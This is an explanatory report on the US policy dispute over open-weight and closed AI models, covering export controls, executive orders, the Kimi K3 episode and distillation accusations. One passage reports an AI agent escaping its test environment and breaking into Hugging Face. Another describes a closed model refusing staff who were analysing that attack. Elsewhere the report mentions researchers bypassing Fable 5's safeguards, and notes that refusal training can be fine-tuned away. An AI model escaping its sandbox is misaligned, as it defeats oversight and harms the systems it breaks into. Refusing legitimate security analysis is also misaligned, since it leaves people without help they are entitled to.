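# The dispute over open-weight and closed AI models in US policy, and why it divides both parties

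## What open-weight models are and who sets US policy on them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, change and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and the public can use it only as a service. Since 2023, US officials, legislators, companies and advocacy groups have argued over whether developers of powerful models should be free to publish them, test them first, or face limits on publishing. Since 2025, they have also argued over Chinese open-weight models, which many American firms now use because they are cheap and good. Republicans and Democrats are each divided on these questions.

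### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A language model answers a question by running the text through calculations that use a very long series of numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model on many examples, adjusting the weights slightly each time until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. In a July 2024 report on published weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, described weights as a record of what the model has learned. The training data, the model's design and the training procedure also affect how well the model works.

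To a user, a model's weights are a file, sometimes a very large one. Kimi K3, which the Beijing laboratory Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). According to the newsletter Interconnected, anyone with the considerable computing power it needs can now run Kimi K3 without dealing with Moonshot. Those running the largest models tend to be firms with rented servers, though smaller models run on a single machine.

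Whoever holds the file can fine-tune it, which means training the model further on new data to give it a skill or manner it lacked, such as the ability to use a language that the original training left out. Fine-tuning takes far less money and expertise than building a model from nothing. The American company Anysphere made the coding model in its product Cursor this way, starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes that case from a congressional report, whose investigators also heard from Airbnb that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, but the adapted model stays on their servers and under their rules.

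Running the model privately matters most to organisations with data they cannot hand over, such as hospitals and banks. It also frees users from the developer's judgement about which requests are acceptable. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, describes a 2026 case in which an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but it refused because the material set off its safety rules. They then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on their own machines, so the sensitive data never left the company.

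Users can also inspect a downloaded model. Researchers can study its weights directly, and a firm can check that the file is exactly the one it meant to install, as the delivery company DoorDash told the congressional investigators it does. Users also keep the model whatever its developer later decides. Meta became known in this field by publishing the weights of its Llama models, then released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. People who had already downloaded Llama kept their copies.

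Each of these freedoms reduces the developer's control. A company that runs a closed model can see the requests coming in, cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack, and fix a fault for every user at once. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for the copies other people run. Deleting the file from Hugging Face does little once others have copies, and in 2023 the French company Mistral released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can shut down.

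The loss is greatest for safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Filters run on the developer's servers, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. The effects of refusal training are in the weights, but a user can fine-tune them away and share the altered copy. People also find phrasings that get past closed models' refusals, which is called jailbreaking. NTIA acknowledged this but judged that open-weight models have far fewer protections overall.

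A developer that expects others to remove its model's safeguards can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing cybersecurity data from its training. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solved 81 per cent of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restriction, so it kept most of the ability.

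### Degrees of release

Several arrangements fall between a closed service and a fully open model, and treating them as the same causes much confusion in the policy debate.

| Degree of release | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | Answers, through an app or a paid connection | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Limited access | Early or fuller access for chosen testers and partners | Unreleased models that companies lend to federal testers |
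| Weights under a restrictive licence | The file, with conditions on its use | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Llama |
| Weights under a free licence | The file, with very few conditions | gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, GLM-5 |
| Full open source | The file, the training code, and the data or a full account of it | OLMo, Pythia |

One form of limited access is a staged release, in which a developer gives vetted researchers access first, watches for problems, and expands access over weeks or months. The federal government has adopted a version of this for the strongest models, giving "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure access before everyone else.

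Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with a restrictive licence. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication on 5 November. Users may run, change and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the model's name on screen. Moonshot's licence for K2, in July 2025, had only the naming rule. The newer resale clause, which K3 also carried, has more force because, as Interconnected pointed out, almost every cloud company that resells models is over the threshold. Few users can run so large a model on their own hardware, so most will use it through cloud services. The clause gives Moonshot back some commercial control over those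 services but does not let it see what people do with the model there.

Some open-weight models have free licences with few restrictions. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 use the Apache 2.0 licence, and Z.ai's GLM-5 uses the MIT licence. Both licences were written for ordinary software and let anyone use a model, modify it and sell the result.

Even these models are not open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Weights alone are not enough, because changing a model thoroughly also takes the complete training code and enough information about the data to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can provide a full description of any data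 they cannot lawfully share. OSPO Alliance (2025), in training material on the definition, listed OLMo and Pythia among the models that meet it and classed Llama and Mixtral as not meeting it, although Mixtral has a free licence.

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank thinks the distinction between open weights and open source makes little practical difference. Most users want a model that is cheap, private and adaptable, and the weights give them that; few would ever retrain one on much of the internet to check that they got the same result. This is a fair account of what customers want, but it is weaker on trust, which is what worries people about Chinese models in particular. Someone who has the weights but no account of the training data can test how a model behaves but cannot look up what its makers trained it on. In Washington, "open source" usually means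 open weights, so readers of speeches and bills have to interpret the term accordingly.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and it does not require access to the stronger model's weights. For example, a company that wants its model to get better at repairing faulty software can send a large collection of broken programs to a leading closed model through the ordinary paid service and store the corrected programs and explanations that come back. It then trains its own model on these pairs, adjusting the weights so that, given the same broken program, its model becomes more likely to produce the stronger model's answer. After enough examples, the weaker model can repair programs that were not in its training data.

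For this reason, keeping weights secret does not fully prevent others from copying a model's abilities. If a company distills a closed model and publishes the weights of its own, anyone can download some of what the closed developer paid to create, and the release cannot be undone. The closed model's filters do not carry over, and the company can discard any refusals before training. The Trump administration has accused Chinese laboratories of building their cheap open models this way, as CNN's *Open vs. closed* explained in August 2026, so the dispute about publishing weights is also about theft. Frank treats distillation as a normal source of modern training data. Developers, including Chinese ones, object when their own models are distilled. For example, the American data company Databricks hosts models from the Chinese developer Moonshot under terms that forbid customers to use the outputs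 to train a competitor.

### Who decides in Washington

No agency is specifically responsible for open-weight models, and Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI. Authority is spread among offices that mainly do other work, and in 2026 the White House took over more of it.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, directed by Michael Kratsios, advises the president on technology and coordinates policy among the agencies. Since October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force has also had a role in AI policy ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). It is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with three other officials. According to Trump's announcement, printed in AFP's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New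 AI Czar* (2026), it answers to the president and the chief of staff.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations to which controlled US exports need a licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at certain points.

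Commerce also houses the government's AI testing unit, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most people in the dispute know. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit tests models for abilities that bear on national security, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and companies take part voluntarily. In May 2026 CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The unit can test foreign open-weight models without an agreement, since anyone can download them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation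 and Standards for Super Intelligence* page lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also lists among the unit's duties the search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

The office is small for the work it has been given. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its independence is also in doubt. By then, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were helping to manage it at the commerce secretary's invitation, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House.

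The Treasury, a less obvious participant, was given a leading role alongside the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and government share information about software flaws and fix them. The three agencies were also to design a voluntary testing framework, under which developers may give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to qualify. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and CNN's sources said in August that the resulting framework excluded open models.

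Two House committees come up repeatedly in this dispute. The select committee on China investigates the Chinese government's strategy and recommends responses, and the Homeland Security Committee oversees the department that includes CISA. The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere why they use Chinese models, and in November 2026 issued the joint report that Uren discusses.

### The three main positions

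Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, represents those who want developers to remain free to publish model weights. In 2026 he urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" in a letter co-signed by Microsoft, Palantir and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The letter (Microsoft, 2026) cites competition, wide access and Americans' control over the technology they rely on. Others want developers to test capable models before release and hold back the weights of any that prove too dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who did not sign Huang's letter, warns that a sufficiently capable open model could help someone turn public information into a biological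 weapon. China hawks in both parties mainly want Chinese models kept out of sensitive American systems and American open-weight models good enough to replace them. Companies on both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to its own. The positions can overlap. The Trump administration strongly supports American open-weight models and has also considered putting Chinese laboratories that publish open-weight models on the Entity List.

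## Federal policy on published weights from 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed about most of AI policy, but between 2023 and 2025 both let developers keep publishing model weights. Biden ordered a study, and his officials concluded that restrictions were premature. Trump revoked Biden's order, and his administration then promoted open-weight models. The controls that federal officials wrote or tried to write applied to closed weights and to models from China.

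### The 2023 executive order

The question reached Washington in early 2023, after someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant only for approved researchers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta about the leak that June. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies, including Meta. The companies promised to protect model weights from theft, but only weights they had not released.

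On 30 October 2023, Biden signed executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report on their strongest models. The requirement covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that did well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and using deception to evade human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which users can remove when the weights are published.

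Until Commerce wrote a more precise test, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies training models above these thresholds had to tell the government what they were training, who held the weights, how they secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

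The order gave Commerce a right to information but no power to block a release, so a developer could report alarming test results and publish the weights the next day. The reporting threshold was also well above the computation used to train the open models of the period. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in July 2024 and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by Meta's account, less than two-fifths of the threshold.

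Biden's order dealt with published weights in a separate passage. It cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, "such as the removal of safeguards within the model". It gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy, and did not restrict publication in the meantime. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened the consultation that February.

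### NTIA's advice to monitor

NTIA delivered its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta published Llama 3.1 and while California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The agency advised against federal restrictions on weights for the time being. It looked at marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible, and concluded that the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out later.

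Much of NTIA's case against restricting open weights rested on how little was known about their effects, as the agency admitted. According to the report, quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if officials could predict perfectly how capable models would become. A ban would have made it harder to learn more by taking away the models that researchers and regulators needed to study. NTIA also doubted that the United States could do much alone, since the effect of any restriction would depend on whether other countries adopted it too.

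NTIA also considered competition. In the report's chapter *Competition, Innovation, Research* (2024), it noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. If the biggest spenders kept the best models to themselves, economic power could concentrate further. NTIA did not claim that open weights would prevent this, and called their effect uncertain. Its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) was more favorable than its analysis, presenting the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available so that small companies, researchers and non-profits could build on earlier work.

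In place of restrictions, NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act when the evidence called for it.

To collect evidence, officials would keep a list of specific dangers, including unlikely ones. For each danger, they would choose warning signs, set the level at which each sign should prompt action, and plan possible responses. For a home-made biological weapon, for example, they might track how well the best models coach a novice through laboratory work, set a score that triggers a review, and prepare limits on weights and tighter controls on the materials an attacker would need.

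This scheme gave special attention to closed models because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA called the delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to measure it when they evaluated the evidence. It reasoned that a restriction works best before an ability appears in a published model, since a release is so hard to undo. The agency also wanted better measures of ability than size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was too small to meet the definition in Biden's order, but on several tests it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which did meet it. Some biological design tools were smaller still.

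When a warning sign passed its threshold, officials could choose from a range of actions. The stricter ones included barring a model from public release, letting the developer offer it only as a service with the weights kept private, and requiring hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA thought such measures needed significant evidence because they would heavily burden open development. For many dangers it preferred measures that didn't restrict models, such as better email filters against fraud or limits on access to dangerous physical materials.

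In the report, NTIA also proposed that the government define a set of models that should go through testing before their developers published the weights, with the results made public where possible. Advocates of testing now press for this idea. The report suggested subsidies for open models too and, on balance, encouraged publication, but it was not binding.

The plan had two weak points. NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The early warning would also work only if closed models stayed well ahead of open ones and officials could examine them in time. Within six months, the new president had revoked the order requiring companies to report on closed models, and a Chinese company had narrowed their lead.

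### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first US export control on model weights. Most of the rule concerned chips. Eighteen allies kept almost unrestricted access to advanced American chips, adversaries including China stayed cut off, and most other countries faced caps (Winter-Levy, 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*).

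BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) makes the case for controlling weights in its preamble. Officials warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting help to make weapons cheaply. They also expected large benefits from the same models in trusted hands. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) adds a concern about enforcement. Chinese companies had already obtained controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and weights would be easier to divert because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly.

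The rule therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Commerce used computing power as a stand-in for a model's ability. Companies based in the United States or the eighteen allied countries could receive such weights without a licence if they stored them under specified security measures. By default, Commerce would refuse licences for exports to anyone else. It also claimed authority over closed models that companies trained abroad on controlled American chips.

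The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" their publication. Commerce included a similar assurance in its conditions for approved data centres, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. Officials judged, as NTIA had, that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

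The exemption also covered any closed model no better than the best published one, on the reasoning that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. The threshold would rise as open models improved. The rule did not require the best open model to be American, so a Chinese laboratory could in principle have loosened US export controls by publishing a stronger one. Commerce tried to stop companies from using open models to get around the rule. A closed model built on an open one came under control if the company had added enough training of its own. According to Perkins Coie, the cutoff for added training was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

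The Biden administration's only binding control on weights covered only closed models and had no immediate effect. Winter-Levy notes that no existing model met the threshold, which Perkins Coie put at about double the training compute of the most advanced ones. The political fight was over chips. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised it in the *Wall Street Journal*. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the department told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

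### Trump's revocation and DeepSeek R1

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Three days later he signed order 14179, reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. In it, he told his advisers to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered his policy of American dominance in AI, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

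The revocation changed little for companies that published weights, because Biden had never limited what they could publish. But it ended the reporting duty, so officials no longer had a general right to see test results for the strongest closed models. NTIA had planned to base its early warnings on those results. The testing unit at NIST survived, but it depended on companies' cooperation.

On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best closed models, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released it under the permissive MIT licence. The company had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and reported that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, though many people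 took it for the full cost. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Before R1, the main argument about China was that American companies were giving free technology to a rival by publishing weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on Meta's Llama 2. After R1, NTIA's point about depending on other countries was no longer theoretical, and supporters of open models could reply that if American companies held back, people around the world would build on Chinese models instead. A restriction on American publishers would also prevent less harm, because an attacker could download a comparable model from China.

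R1 also made NTIA's plan harder to carry out. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. It counts DeepSeek among the releases that then narrowed the gap. A shorter gap leaves officials less time between seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model and finding it in one that anyone can download. Meta's Llama 4, the main American entry of 2025, fell short of expectations. New models were also spreading fast. By July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

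Having less time is a reason to prepare restrictions sooner, but the presence of a strong foreign publisher is a reason to expect less from them. Neither point shows that R1 itself was dangerous. The second point prevailed in Washington and also appealed to companies. On 31 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August the company published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Some members of Congress responded differently, introducing bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

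### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its position on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which order 14179 had called for. The plan gives practical reasons to want open-source and open-weight models, including privacy for sensitive data, start-ups' independence from any one supplier and academics' need for weights in rigorous experiments. It also gives a strategic reason: open models could become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide, so the United States should have leading ones "founded on American values". The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer, but says the government should create favourable conditions for open models.

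The measures that follow are modest, and most of them concern computing power:

- The government would help to develop a better financial market for computing power, on the model of the spot and forward markets for commodities. Start-ups and academics could then buy what they need without signing long contracts with the largest cloud companies.
- It would expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, models and data, with help from technology companies, and would prepare it for permanent operation.
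- The White House science office would publish a new national plan for AI research and development.
- NTIA would bring together interested parties to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The plan encouraged publication but offered little to pay for it. None of the listed measures funds training a frontier American open model, the most expensive part of matching DeepSeek. Biden's 2023 order had already launched a pilot of the research resource, and NTIA had called it a promising way to subsidise open models in its report.

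Under another passage, the government's testers were to examine leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September.

### The measures against Chinese models that officials stopped

While the White House was promoting American open models, other officials wanted to act against Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported four attempts in 2025. That summer, Commerce circulated draft rules inside the administration that would have targeted Chinese open-source models, using the powers to protect domestic supply chains that it had used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. Commerce also considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List. The NSA and the office of the national cyber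 director considered an advisory about the dangers of Chinese laboratories, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

The hosting order would probably have amounted to a ban. Testers can look for hidden behaviour in a model but cannot prove that none exists, and few companies would accept open-ended liability for a product they can replace.

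None of the four went ahead. According to Axios, officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them all. It names Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, as a key voice on that side. The account depends on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor Commerce responded to Axios' questions. A later Axios article, *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), repeats the four measures but relies on the outlet's earlier reporting, so it does not independently confirm them.

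The blocked measures would have limited what American companies could do with weights already published abroad, without restricting American developers' freedom to publish their own. The officials who stopped them were defending American users' access to foreign open models, a broader freedom than the Action Plan had endorsed.

### Different reasons for the same choice

The Biden and Trump administrations shared some reasons for not restricting the publication of model weights. Both wanted small companies and researchers to have models they could adapt, and both hoped open models would limit dependence on a few large suppliers. They differed on what would lead them to restrict publication.

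Biden's officials made their support for open weights conditional on the evidence. NTIA left open the option of restrictions, and Commerce based the Diffusion Rule on its judgement of the benefits and risks of publishing weights at the time. Under this approach, officials would have needed to reconsider if open models had become much better at helping people make weapons, whether the developer was American or Chinese.

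The Trump administration valued open models mainly as a way to win a competition. Trump's orders consistently described the aim in those terms. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 order directed at state AI laws, still opened by linking leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". On this view, a more capable open model is a success if it is American and a threat if it is Chinese. The Action Plan named no level of ability at which an American developer should keep its weights private.

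Biden's officials designed a way to decide when published weights become too dangerous, but they left office without building it. The Trump administration chose to favour American open models without settling what to do about the Chinese open models that American companies were already adopting.

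## The 2026 contest over Chinese open-weight models

Between April and July 2026, the Trump administration began to restrain the strongest American closed models. Then a Chinese company announced an open-weight model that came close to them, and officials debated whether to punish the company or keep its models out of American products. By early August they had backed away from both ideas and left open models out of their new testing framework.

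### Restraints on American closed models

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The announcement hastened the administration's work on AI security, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI czar (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

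The version he signed on 2 June was milder. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners saw it, while the signed order allows 30. Some in the industry wanted 14. The order counts a model as a "covered frontier model" only if it is good enough at cyber operations, which officials measure with classified tests. It does not distinguish between open and closed models.

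Ten days later the government went much further. On 9 June Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and put Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, on general sale. On the evening of 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would switch off both for everyone.

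The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answered that less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were strong, but does not say they confirmed the comparison with other models.

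Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became publicly available again the next day.

OpenAI received similar but milder treatment. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described these companies as government-approved, while OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer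 systems. It set the general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

The government could act this quickly because Anthropic and OpenAI ran every copy of their models. One letter was enough to cut off all of Fable's customers in an evening. Officials had no similar way to withdraw Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic said could do the work that had prompted the recall.

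### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July, a week after OpenAI's general release date for GPT-5.6, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The company claimed that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's new models. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

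K3 was also cheaper than its American competitors. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for text, while Fable cost $50 and GPT-5.6 Sol $30. But K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Z.ai charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek $0.87 for V4. Customers who only wanted a low price already had those models, so K3's appeal was quality close to that of the best American models for a third to a half of the price.

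Outside tests supported part of Moonshot's claim. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when people compared the models' web-page code without knowing which model had written it, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But a joint evaluation by the federal testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found K3 far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, although it set a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped the testers develop exploits without refusing. CAISI cautioned that K3's overall cyber score was less certain than other models' because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Even so, Gordon's description of K3 at launch as a "Mythos-level model" did not hold for hacking, the ability that had made Mythos alarming.

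K3 was several months behind the best closed models overall. In April, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 at least four months behind and most likely six. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between them is only a rough sign that the gap was closing.

### The accusation of theft

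On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable to develop K3, and said the government had information that it had done so (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch between access methods to avoid detection. He also claimed that the company had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which export controls bar Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies (Fortune, 2026).

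The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau was already investigating how Moonshot and other Chinese firms had obtained their chips, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

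Moonshot probably learned from American models to some degree, and Zvi called K3 "somewhat distilled". But Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks before K3 appeared, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so its outputs could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. Older Claude models had been available for much longer, and earlier in 2026 Anthropic had written to members of Congress accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling them on an industrial scale. Gordon notes that an American company, Thinking Machines, in turn used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for Inkling, which it released the day before K3.

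### What officials weighed

Kratsios made his accusation while senior officials were arguing about how far to intervene. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* account of the debate, based on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former officials and industry figures. Officials in the debate included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist for the makers of Chinese open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with those makers. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use and whether Commerce should write new rules.

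These measures would have affected American users differently. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would have limited its purchases from American suppliers, but Americans could still have downloaded its models. The cloud ban would have come closer to keeping K3 out of American products. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and a ban on doing business with Moonshot would have stopped them from signing. The cloud ban was stricter on its face than the hosting order that the White House considered in 2025.

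Bessent spoke most openly about punishment, saying that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found them guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Kratsios made the accusation and called the theft "unacceptable". By August, Lutnick was considering ways to encourage American laboratories to release open models, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The Decoder's summary does not include a position for Wiles.

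Sacks argued against intervention. He was no longer AI czar or involved in the government's daily work, but he co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, and Trump still listened to him. "The Kimi Panic needs to stop," he wrote on X, crediting Trump's light regulation for America's lead. He told Axios that the danger was controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules to keep out their competitors.

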